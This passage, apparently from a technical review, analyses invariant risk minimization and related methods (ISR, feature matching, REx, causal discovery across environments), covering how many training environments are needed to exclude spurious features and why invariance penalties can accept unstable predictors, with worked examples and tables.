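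Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered this for IRM in a Gaussian model at the population level. The label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, nature draws $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$:

$$z_c\sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_s\sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_s).$$

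The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner sees only $x$. The function $f$ loses no information, but the learner does not know how to undo it. In the results on counting environments $f$ is linear. (For non-linear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse failure of the IRM penalty, which more environments cure only if they nearly cover the possible ones.)

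### How spurious features can pass the test

Suppose the representation extracts a single number $t=p\cdot z_s$ from the spurious features, where $p$ is a vector of length 1. Given the label, $t$ is normal with mean $y\,p\cdot\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Dividing one normal density by the other gives

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid t)}{P(y=-1\mid t)}=2\,\frac{p\cdot\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\,t+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

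The environment enters only through $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. If this ratio has the same value $\tilde\mu$ in all $E$ training environments, one classifier on $t$ is optimal in all of them, and $t$ passes the IRM test. So $p$ has to satisfy

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2\qquad\text{for } e=1,\dots,E.$$

These are $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, and requiring $p$ to have length 1 only fixes $\tilde\mu$. A solution exists whenever the means are linearly independent, as they generally are when $E\le d_s$.

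IRM selects such a feature because $t$ carries information about the label that $z_c$ lacks. Using both gives a lower loss than using $z_c$ alone, and IRM picks the representation with the lowest loss among those that satisfy its constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the exact optimum of IRM therefore relies on spurious features when there are $E\le d_s$ environments and the means are linearly independent.

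For example, suppose there is one invariant feature $z_c$ with mean 1, two spurious features, equally likely classes, and all variances equal to 1. The spurious means are $(3,1)$ in one training environment and $(1,3)$ in the other. The direction $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives $t$ a mean of $4/\sqrt2\approx2.83$ in both environments, so the best coefficient on $t$ is 5.66 in each. No other spurious direction has the same best coefficient in both environments, and IRM's best solution combines $z_c$ with $t$.

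| Spurious mean | Accuracy of $z_c$ | Accuracy of $t$ | Accuracy of both (the IRM solution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$, training | 84.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| $(1,3)$, training | 84.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| $(-3,-1)$, new | 84.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Adding a third training environment with mean $(2,-1)$ rules out $t$, because the mean of $t$ there is only 0.71 and the best coefficient is 1.41. No other combination of the spurious features passes either. For the projections of $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ to be equal, both spurious features must have the same weight, and matching the projection of $(2,-1)$ as well requires that weight to be zero.

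Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor that uses only spurious features and ignores $z_c$ can pass the test and outperform the invariant predictor in every training environment where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$, given a mild condition on class balance. In the small case, the left side is 2.83 and the right side is 1. In their simulations, the inequality held until the number of environments reached roughly $d_s-d_c$.

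A 2020 experiment tested IRM on data with 3 invariant and 6 spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as the environments stayed similar. With up to six training environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed badly when the experimenters reversed the sign of the spurious means. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant predictor. It occasionally did so with six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. The runs were also unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the experimenters tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

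### When the count binds every method

In the small case, no method can do better than IRM, although a proof about IRM's optimum doesn't establish this by itself. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two original spurious features, and consider a second world in which $t$ is the invariant feature, with mean 2.83, and the spurious features are $z_c$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. The spurious features in this world have means $(1,\sqrt2)$ in one training environment and $(1,-\sqrt2)$ in the other. Because all the variances are 1, both worlds produce exactly the same training data. But a predictor must ignore $t$ to be safe in every new environment of the original world, and must use only $t$ to be safe in every new environment of the second.

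The argument extends to any number of dimensions. If the variances do not change, environments differ only in their means, and $E$ means can differ along at most $E-1$ directions. When $E\le d_s$, at least $d_c+1$ directions therefore look the same in every environment, and the data do not show which $d_c$ of them are invariant. In this version of the model, any method therefore needs more than $d_s$ environments to identify the invariant directions.

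The number of environments needed depends on how the features are mixed. A learner who knew that the three features in the small case were observed separately would need only two environments, because the mean of each spurious feature changes between them and the mean of $z_c$ does not. For variables observed separately, identification conditions such as that of Fan and colleagues concern sets of variables, not the number of environments. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions, including that spurious predictors never exactly compensate for an omitted true one.

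### One more than the number of spurious dimensions, or two

Researchers usually quote the other half of the theorem as "$d_s+1$ environments are enough for IRM". That is right when the variances are equal, but it can fail when they differ. Take a feature that mixes both kinds, $t=a\cdot z_c+b\cdot z_s$. The best coefficient on $t$ is twice its mean divided by its variance, so $t$ passes if, for some constant $\rho$,

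$$a\cdot\mu_c+b\cdot\mu_e=\rho\big(\|a\|^2\sigma_c^2+\|b\|^2\sigma_e^2\big)\qquad\text{for all } e.$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change with the environment, so this equation is linear in the spurious means and variances. If the variances are all equal, $d_s+1$ means in general position force $b=0$. If they differ, the variance acts as one more coordinate, and excluding every such equation takes $d_s+2$ environments.

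An example with one spurious feature shows why the extra environment matters. Let the invariant feature have mean 1 and variance 1 in both environments, and let the spurious feature have mean 1 and variance 1 in the first and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The feature $t=(1+\sqrt2)z_c+z_s$ then has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first environment and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is 0.5 in both, so $t$ passes the invariance test with $d_s+1=2$ environments. Its accuracy is 90.4% in the first and 93.1% in the second, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature, so IRM would choose $t$. Adding a third environment where the spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 3 would exclude it.

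This does not contradict the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. They assume that no training mean is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1, and that a certain ratio of combined variances to combined weights differs between at least two environments. With $d_s+1$ environments, only one linear relation holds among the means, and it gives every environment the same ratio, so the second assumption fails. Their proof therefore starts to apply at $d_s+2$ environments. The difference of one environment hardly matters when $d_s$ is large.

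### Comparison with the original guarantee

The guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues for a linear representation of rank $r$ in $d$ input dimensions asks for more than $d-r+d/r$ environments in "linear general position". Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise in the invariant relation. For every non-zero vector $v$, the environments must satisfy

$$\dim\operatorname{span}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,v-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]\Big\}_{e}>d-r.$$

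Each vector in the braces is half the gradient of the squared error in one environment, at a predictor that differs from the invariant one by $v$. If a classifier on the representation is optimal in all environments, the representation must map all these gradients to zero. A representation of rank $r$ maps only a $(d-r)$-dimensional subspace to zero, and the gradients span more than $d-r$ dimensions unless $v=0$, so the predictor must be the invariant one.

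With 3 invariant and 6 spurious dimensions, observed without extra coordinates, this guarantee requires more than 9 environments at rank 3, while 7 or 8 are enough in the Gaussian model. If the same nine features were embedded in images of 784 pixels, the guarantee would require more than 1,042 environments, because the requirement depends on the number of input dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the IRM objective does not fix the rank. The required number of environments falls as the rank rises, but any linear predictor can also come from a representation of rank 1, for which the guarantee requires more than $2d-1$ environments.

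Arjovsky and colleagues call their count pessimistic, and their synthetic tests support this. With three training environments and ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions, IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM. The design helps explain this result, because the tests extend their example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, in which only $\sigma^2$ changes. If $X_2$ is a vector of ten effects with weights $b$, the IRM gradient has the form $2[\sigma^2Q+\|b\|^2]$, where $Q$ does not depend on the environment. It can vanish at two values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=0$. Two environments therefore exclude all ten effects, because the effects' own noise stays fixed while everything else changes in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

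### Using the variances

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, look for the directions in which the data do not change instead of searching for a stable classifier. They use the Gaussian model with linear mixing, $x=Az_c+Bz_s$. Among examples with label 1, the average input in environment $e$ is $A\mu_c+B\mu_e$, so averages from different environments differ only by combinations of the columns of $B$. Their algorithm, ISR-Mean, finds the directions in which these averages do not vary, projects the data onto them and trains an ordinary classifier there. It needs $d_s+1$ environments, even when the variances differ. In the small case with means $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the averages of both $z_c$ and $t$ are the same in the two environments, and a third environment rules out $t$.

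Their other algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses covariances. Within a class, the covariance of the inputs is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment from another cancels the invariant part:

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

This matrix sends a direction to zero exactly when that direction contains no spurious feature. Two environments are therefore enough for any number of spurious dimensions, provided $\sigma_1\neq\sigma_2$. No method can work with only one, so ISR-Cov needs the fewest environments possible. Both algorithms avoid the non-convex optimisation of IRM, since they need only an eigenvalue decomposition and an ordinary classifier.

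ISR-Cov needs few environments because, by assumption, a single number $\sigma_e$ governs the spread of all the spurious features, so one change in that number exposes every spurious direction. If the variance of only half of them changed, the other half would cancel in the subtraction, as the invariant features do, and ISR-Cov would keep them. If the variances in the two environments are close, sampling noise hides the difference, so Wang and colleagues recommend combining several pairs of environments.

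In their 2022 simulations, with five invariant dimensions, five spurious dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor when there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two or more when the variances differed. On real data, they applied both methods to the internal features of trained networks, where the model need not hold. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. On features from a different pretrained network, ISR-Mean did better, reaching 71.8%, compared with 55.8% for ISR-Cov and 53.0% for an ordinary linear classifier. Both methods improved accuracy in both tests, but these results are weak evidence that variances behave in practice as ISR-Cov assumes.

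Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed, because each class has its own average in each environment. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), an extension of this work, proves that about $d_s/k+1$ environments are enough with $k$ classes. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The regression version still needs $d_s+1$ environments.

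### A logarithmic number of environments

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, let the spurious covariance change in a less regular way. In each environment it is

$$\Sigma_s^e=\bar\Sigma_s^e+G_eG_e^\top,$$

where an adversary may choose $\bar\Sigma_s^e$, up to a bound on its size, and $G_e$ is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers. The random part makes it very unlikely that many spurious directions happen to look alike in several environments.

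IRM still fails here when $E\le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent. A spurious direction $u$ passes the test if $u^\top\Sigma_s^eu=u^\top\mu_e$ in every environment. Each equation describes an ellipsoid through the origin, and Chen and colleagues use a topological argument to prove that the ellipsoids also meet at a nonzero point.

ERM also fails if its training accuracy is high enough. Let $w=(w_1,w_2)$ be a linear classifier of length 1 on the invariant and spurious features, and let $\sigma$ be a lower bound on their standard deviation in any direction. Suppose the classifier's accuracy in every training environment corresponds to a mean score for the correct label of at least $2\|\mu_c\|/\sigma$ standard deviations. Then $w_1\cdot\mu_c+w_2\cdot\mu_e\ge2\|\mu_c\|$. The invariant part contributes at most $\|\mu_c\|$, so the spurious part contributes at least $\|\mu_c\|$. In a new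 environment with the spurious mean reversed, the total is zero or negative, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time. Chen and colleagues argue that ERM will usually meet this condition, because spurious features are more numerous and together give a stronger signal.

Their own algorithm divides the training environments into small groups and uses a fresh group in each round. It finds the largest set of directions along which the class-conditional covariances agree throughout the group, and keeps only those directions for the next round. The covariances always agree along the invariant directions, so these are never discarded. With high probability, a group of roughly constant size removes at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so none are left after $O(\log d_s)$ rounds. For 1,024 spurious dimensions, this takes about ten rounds but more than ten environments, because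 the size of each group includes constants and further logarithmic factors. IRM, by comparison, cannot be relied on with 1,024 environments or fewer. The algorithm also needs the number of invariant dimensions as input, and the theorem does not bound the time needed to find the best projection.

The proof requires fresh groups because a projection chosen to fit one group depends on that group's random covariances but is independent of the next group's. A spurious direction that survived one group by chance can therefore survive the next only by chance.

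Chen and colleagues mention an algorithm that would need only a constant number of environments under the same assumption, and Wang and colleagues describe it as similar to ISR-Cov. But Chen and colleagues call it "extremely brittle" and tied to the data model, and they prefer feature matching because it carries over to neural networks. In their 2021 tests with 3 invariant dimensions, 32 spurious dimensions and 3 to 15 environments, feature matching had the highest test accuracy. On digit images with added noise, matching features at several layers of a network worked better than matching them only at the last layer, but this depended on making the layers progressively narrower.

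All of these methods require the distribution of the invariant features given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires only a stable prediction of the label from the features. In the example with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the variance of the true cause $X_1$ given $Y$ is $\sigma^2/2$, which is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, so a method that matched covariances would discard $X_1$. These methods need fewer environments, but they risk discarding the right feature when their assumption is wrong.

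### Two auxiliary environments for a whole causal graph

*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that just three environments, one base and two auxiliary, are enough to identify the entire causal graph of the observed variables. This holds for any number of variables and any form of the non-linear equations. The graph then shows which variables are direct causes of the label.

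Their proof compares the slopes of the log densities. Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$, with independent noise terms $s_1$ and $s_2$, and write $p_0$ for the base environment and $p_e$ for an auxiliary one. The difference in slope with respect to $x_2$ is

$$\Delta_{e,2}=\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_2}\cdot\frac{\partial}{\partial s_2}\big[\log p_0(s_2)-\log p_e(s_2)\big].$$

The factor $\partial s_2/\partial x_2$ comes from the causal equation and may depend on $x_1$, but it is the same in every environment. It therefore cancels in the ratio $\Delta_{1,2}/\Delta_{2,2}$, which depends only on $s_2$ and so is independent of $X_1$. The corresponding ratio for $X_1$ involves both noise terms and is not independent of $X_2$. This difference identifies $X_2$ as the variable that causes no others. One can then remove $X_2$ and repeat the step on the remaining variables. Forming the ratio requires two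 auxiliary environments.

The result relies heavily on its assumptions. There must be no causal loops, no hidden common causes and no selection of the data. The map from noise terms to observed variables must be smooth and invertible, and every statistical independence must reflect the structure of the graph (faithfulness). Most importantly, every noise distribution must change between environments, and nothing else may. The causal equations must stay fixed for the label's effects as well as for the label.

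Montagna and Locatello's result is compatible with the linear threshold because the settings differ. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the learner sees only a mixture of the features, and the strength of the link from the label to a spurious feature changes between environments, which Montagna and Locatello rule out. Montagna and Locatello also require the label's noise to change between environments, whereas Peters and colleagues assume it stays the same. Montagna and Locatello show that the data can be used to check whether some noise terms did not change, but leave open how much of the graph is still identifiable when that happens.

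Montagna and Locatello tested the idea on simulated graphs of 3 to 20 variables, with three environments and 3,000 observations from each. The estimated ordering got about 10% of causal links wrong for 3 variables and 30% for 20, while the rival methods did no better than a random ordering. Those rivals were easy to beat because they were designed for data from a single environment, in which the direction of causation was not identifiable. The paper presents the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

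### Measuring how different the environments are

So far each condition has been all or nothing: the environments either differ in the required way or do not. Zhou and colleagues give the difference a size. They look for a $k$-dimensional invariant subspace of a $d$-dimensional input, which leaves $d-k$ spurious dimensions. Their separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how far the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones, moves between environments. It takes the feature that moves most. In their main example each environment links the spurious features to the label with its own vector of strengths,

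$$X_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}Y+\text{noise}.$$

If the predictable part of the label has variance 1, $\gamma$ is then simply the largest change in any one strength:

$$\gamma=\max_j\Big(\max_e\mu_j^{(e)}-\min_e\mu_j^{(e)}\Big).$$

A large $\gamma$ does not guarantee that every spurious direction changes. For that, Zhou and colleagues use the environment-difference matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^\top.$$

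When two environments have strengths $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, $\gamma$ is 2, but the eigenvalues of $\mathcal F$ are 8 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction $(1,1)$, along which the two environments are identical. Adding a third environment with strengths $(2,-1)$ raises the eigenvalues to about 25.8 and 4.2, and there is no longer a direction along which all the environments are identical.

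Zhou and colleagues prove that the invariant subspace is identifiable, apart from exact coincidences, if $\mathcal F$ has full rank $d-k$. Differences between $|\mathcal E|$ vectors span at most $|\mathcal E|-1$ dimensions, so full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, again one more than the number of spurious dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If the strengths are identical in every environment, however, the subspace cannot be identified from any amount of data.

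They also derive how many samples each environment must supply. The critical number is

$$n^*=C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}.$$

The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of free parameters that specify the subspace. With more than $2n^*$ samples per environment, some estimator (not necessarily a fast one) has a squared error of order $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal E|\gamma^2)$. With fewer than $n^*/2$, every estimator's worst-case error stays above a fixed constant. For a given $\gamma$, only the total sample size $n|\mathcal E|$ matters, however it is divided among environments, and halving $\gamma$ quadruples the total required.

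This formula needs strong regularity assumptions. The data must be Gaussian with well-behaved covariances, and the violation of invariance must grow at least quadratically with distance from the true subspace, without coming near zero anywhere else. Zhou and colleagues state that they assume this regularity and do not derive it in general. They also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least a constant times $\gamma^2$. For $\gamma>0$, this forces $\mathcal F$ to have full rank, which requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Their remark that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones is plausible, but the theorem supports it only when there are at least that many environments.

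The synthetic tests don't meet the theorem's rank requirement. The default setup has 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments, so $\mathcal F$ has rank at most 3, while the theorem would need 16. The task is also easier than the theorem's, because the features arrive unmixed and the method only has to select the 4 invariant ones. The score is the fraction of selected features that are truly invariant.

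| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking 4 features out of 20 at random would score 0.20 on average, so the method apparently learned nothing at $\gamma=0.1$. Increasing diversity brought the largest gain, but the rows have different baselines and the changes differ in size. In the formula for $n^*$, a sixfold rise in $\gamma$ is equivalent to 36 times as much data, while the samples row shows a tenfold increase in data.

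The image experiments are harder to interpret. On coloured digits, IRM's accuracy in the worst group rose from 61% at $\gamma=0$ to 84% at $\gamma=0.8$. But ERM, which does not use environment labels, rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. At $\gamma=0$ the two training environments have the same distribution, so IRM's seven-point lead there cannot come from differences between them. For photographs of faces and birds, Zhou and colleagues created the "high diversity" setting by cutting the strength of the spurious correlation from 0.9 to zero. That would help almost any method, and on the birds it reduced IRM's lead over ERM from six points to two.

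## Why invariance penalties can accept an unstable predictor

Varied environments can make the stable relation identifiable, but a training method finds it only if its objective ranks the stable predictor above the unstable ones. IRM's objective does not always do this, even with infinite data and a perfect optimiser. The form of IRM that people use in practice imposes a much weaker condition than the original definition. A very flexible model can also satisfy this condition near the training data without satisfying it elsewhere.

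### An unstable rule with zero penalty

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured-digit task to two bits. The label $Y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The input $X_1$, which stands for digit shape, differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The input $X_2$, which stands for colour, differs from it with probability $\beta_e$, which varies by environment. With squared error and any two environments that have different $\beta_e$, only two predictors, the constant zero and $(1-2\alpha)X_1$, satisfy the constraint in the original definition of IRM.

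The practical form, which IRMv1 turns into a penalty, allows only a linear classifier on top of the learned features. This amounts to asking whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would improve it. For a rule $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, no such constant helps in environment $e$ if

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2,\qquad a=1-2\alpha,\quad b_e=1-2\beta_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $w_2(2aw_1-1)=0$. If $w_2=0$, we get the two expected solutions. Otherwise

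$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These extra solutions, which use the colour, exist when $a^2>1/2$, which means $\alpha<0.146$ or $\alpha>0.854$. The original coloured-digit task has $\alpha=0.25$, which happens to fall in the range where the linear form gives the right answer.

Kamath and colleagues' main example has $\alpha=0.1$ and training environments with $\beta_e=0.2$ and $0.25$. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

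| Predictor | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.9$ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the new environment, but the predictor they give has a loss of 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

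The linear form relies more on colour than ERM does, and performs worse when the colours reverse. The harm here is misplaced confidence, since all three non-zero rules have the same sign as $X_1$ and so classify 90% of cases correctly in every environment.

More environments of this kind do not help, because the gradient in the penalty is linear in $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, it is zero at all of them. The linear form still selects the unstable rule if the training values of $\beta_e$ average less than about 0.28. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution towards the unstable rule, raising the weight on colour from 0.25 to 0.33. Kamath and colleagues found similar solutions for the logistic loss when $\alpha$ is below 0.077.

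In their 2021 experiments with neural networks, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original coloured digits. In the failure setting, the two methods did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse. The failure was easier to see in a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

### What the linear form leaves unchecked

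With squared error, full IRM requires the average label at each value of the prediction to be the same in every environment. The linear form requires only that the prediction be uncorrelated with its error. This condition is a single average over all predictions, so errors at different predictions can cancel.

In the example, when both bits are 1, the unstable rule predicts 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$, it predicts 0.294, and the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The prediction is slightly too high in the common case and too low in the rare one, and the two errors cancel exactly in both environments. A flexible classifier could correct each error separately, and the best correction would differ between the environments, so the rule fails the full constraint. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) describes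 this as a basic design flaw. IRM enforces invariance indirectly, through a shared classifier, and this fails when the classifier's form is restricted.

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments in which the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, but no invariant rule uses both. The distribution of $X_2$ depends on a parameter $\theta_e$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. The rule $0.3X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47, while $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta_e$. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, whose loss in new environments can approach 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero. The difference is small, but the example shows that an invariant relation does not imply an invariant loss. Requiring the joint distribution of prediction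 and label to stay the same would fix the problem, but no predictor can meet that requirement if the label is more common in some environments than in others.

### Sensitivity to sampling

Both forms of IRM require exact equality between environments, which finite samples almost never provide. Kamath and colleagues illustrated this with three environments in which $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta_e$ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. With exact distributions, both forms find the invariant predictor. They then imitated sampling noise by changing $\alpha$ to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and shifting $\beta_e$ by similar amounts. A rule $wX_1$ with $w\neq0$ now has to satisfy $w=0.51$, $w=0.49$ and $w=0.498$ at once. Only the zero predictor satisfies the linear form's constraint. An error of half a percentage point is typical with about 7,500 samples per environment, so the problem is not limited to tiny datasets.

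IRMv1 tolerates the noise if $\lambda$ is moderate, but above some threshold its solution jumps to the zero predictor. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing $\lambda$ at a suitable rate as the sample grows might recover the population solution of the linear form. That solution may still be the unstable rule. They also propose relaxing full IRM so that the classifier need only be nearly optimal in each environment, but in 2021 they had no practical way to implement this.

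### A predictor that changes its rule away from the training data

The non-linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues relies instead on a representation flexible enough to treat some inputs differently from others. It uses their Gaussian model with $d_s$ spurious dimensions, but the function that produces the input from the features no longer has to be linear. For simplicity, we set every spurious variance to 1.

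Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon>1$, around every training mean $\mu_e$ and its negative $-\mu_e$, which are the centres of the spurious features for the two labels. Let $\mathcal B$ be the union of these balls, and define the representation

$$\Phi(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0)&\text{if }z_s\in\mathcal B,\\(z_c,\,z_s)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier on top uses the weights that ERM would give to each feature. The predictor then equals the invariant predictor inside $\mathcal B$ and the ERM predictor outside it.

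Nearly all the training data lie inside $\mathcal B$, because in high dimensions the distance between a sample and its mean is rarely much more than $\sqrt{d_s}$. The probability of falling outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\big\{-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big\}.$$

With $d_s=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, the probability that the constructed predictor and the invariant one could differ on a given sample is at most about $3.7\times10^{-6}$. Finding such a sample would take at least about 270,000 draws on average.

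The penalty is even smaller. The weights on the invariant features are optimal everywhere, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The spurious features contribute only outside $\mathcal B$, where their contribution is at most the probability of being there times the typical size of $z_s$. The penalty squares this quantity, and its average over the environments is of order

$$p_\epsilon^2\big(c_\epsilon d_s+\overline{\|\mu\|^2}\big),$$

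where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and the last term is the average squared length of the training means. If that average is 100, the bounds in the proof put the penalty below $10^{-7}$ in the example. Any reduction in loss from using the spurious features outside $\mathcal B$ is roughly proportional to the probability of being there, not to its square. For a fixed $\lambda$ and a large enough $d_s$, the constructed predictor can therefore score better than the invariant one. A very large $\lambda$ would count against it, but with finite data that can lead to the zero predictor.

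In a new environment the predictor behaves like ERM if the spurious mean is far from all the balls. The theorem requires a distance of at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta>0$. The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a fraction

$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the new data, where $E$ is the number of training environments. With ten environments and the same $d_s$ and $\epsilon$, a distance of 44 makes $q$ less than 0.1%. This is further than necessary, because the proof takes the noise along a single direction to have variance $d_s$ when the variance is only 1. With the correct variance, a distance of about 18 gives a bound below 0.1%. For comparison, two means drawn from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart.

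Behaving like ERM is harmless if the spurious relation still holds, but not if it has reversed. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a new mean $-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$ and assume that ERM's weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment. If the reversed signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant one, the error rate is above $97.5\%-q$. Reversing a training mean and doubling its length can cause this failure, for example if all the training means have length 20. Reversing the mean without changing its length does not, because $-\mu_e$ is the centre of a ball.

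Each additional environment adds only two balls. In 100 dimensions, filling a region with twice the radius of one ball takes at least $2^{100}$ balls, or about $10^{30}$. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments would have to cover approximately the whole space of possible shifts. ERM could then be expected to perform just as well, so IRM would be unnecessary.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. This objection does not apply to their own example, because all four combinations of the two bits occur in every environment.

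### Penalties proposed since

Risk extrapolation (REx), a popular alternative to IRM, penalises the variance of the loss across environments. It rejects the unstable two-bit rule because that rule's loss, $0.25-0.165\,b_e$, changes with the environment. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines this condition with IRMv1 to address the two-bit failure. Of the four linear rules with zero IRMv1 penalty, only the zero predictor and the invariant predictor have the same loss in every environment, and the invariant predictor has the lower loss.

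REx still has the other failures, however. When there are too few environments and the variances are equal, the combination of spurious features that passes the IRM test also has the same loss in every training environment, so the variance penalty is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a purely spurious predictor can have a constant error rate even when the variances differ. The non-linear construction also works against REx with almost no change. The constructed predictor differs from the invariant one on at most a fraction $p_\epsilon$ of the training data, so its error rate varies by at most $p_\epsilon$ between environments, and the variance of the error rates is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$.

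Equal loss can also be the wrong requirement. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) points out that an invariant predictor may have different losses across environments because the distribution of the invariant features shifts. The rule $0.3X_2$ above is an example. If $X_2$ were the only input, the only multiples of it with the same loss in every environment would be $0$ and $0.6X_2$, both with a loss of 0.5. The rule $0.3X_2$ has a lower loss in every environment, but a strong variance penalty would reject it.

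Changing how the environments' penalties are combined does not help if an unstable predictor has zero penalty in every environment. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) either replaces the sum of the IRMv1 penalties with an expression that gives extra weight to the largest or adds the penalties' variance to the sum. Both versions are zero whenever the IRMv1 penalty is zero in every environment, so, like IRMv1, they do not penalize the unstable two-bit rule.

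### Requiring a shared optimal code

A September 2026 analysis, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, asks whether a shared-optimality constraint works better with a different kind of objective. Maximal coding rate reduction trains a representation by its geometry. It spreads the data out as a whole while keeping each class compact, so that the classes end up in perpendicular directions. With second-moment matrices $M$ for all the data and $M_y$ for class $y$, which has probability $p_y$, the objective to maximise is

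$$J=\tfrac12\log\det(I+aM)-\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\log\det(I+aM_y),$$

where $a>0$ reflects the precision of the code.

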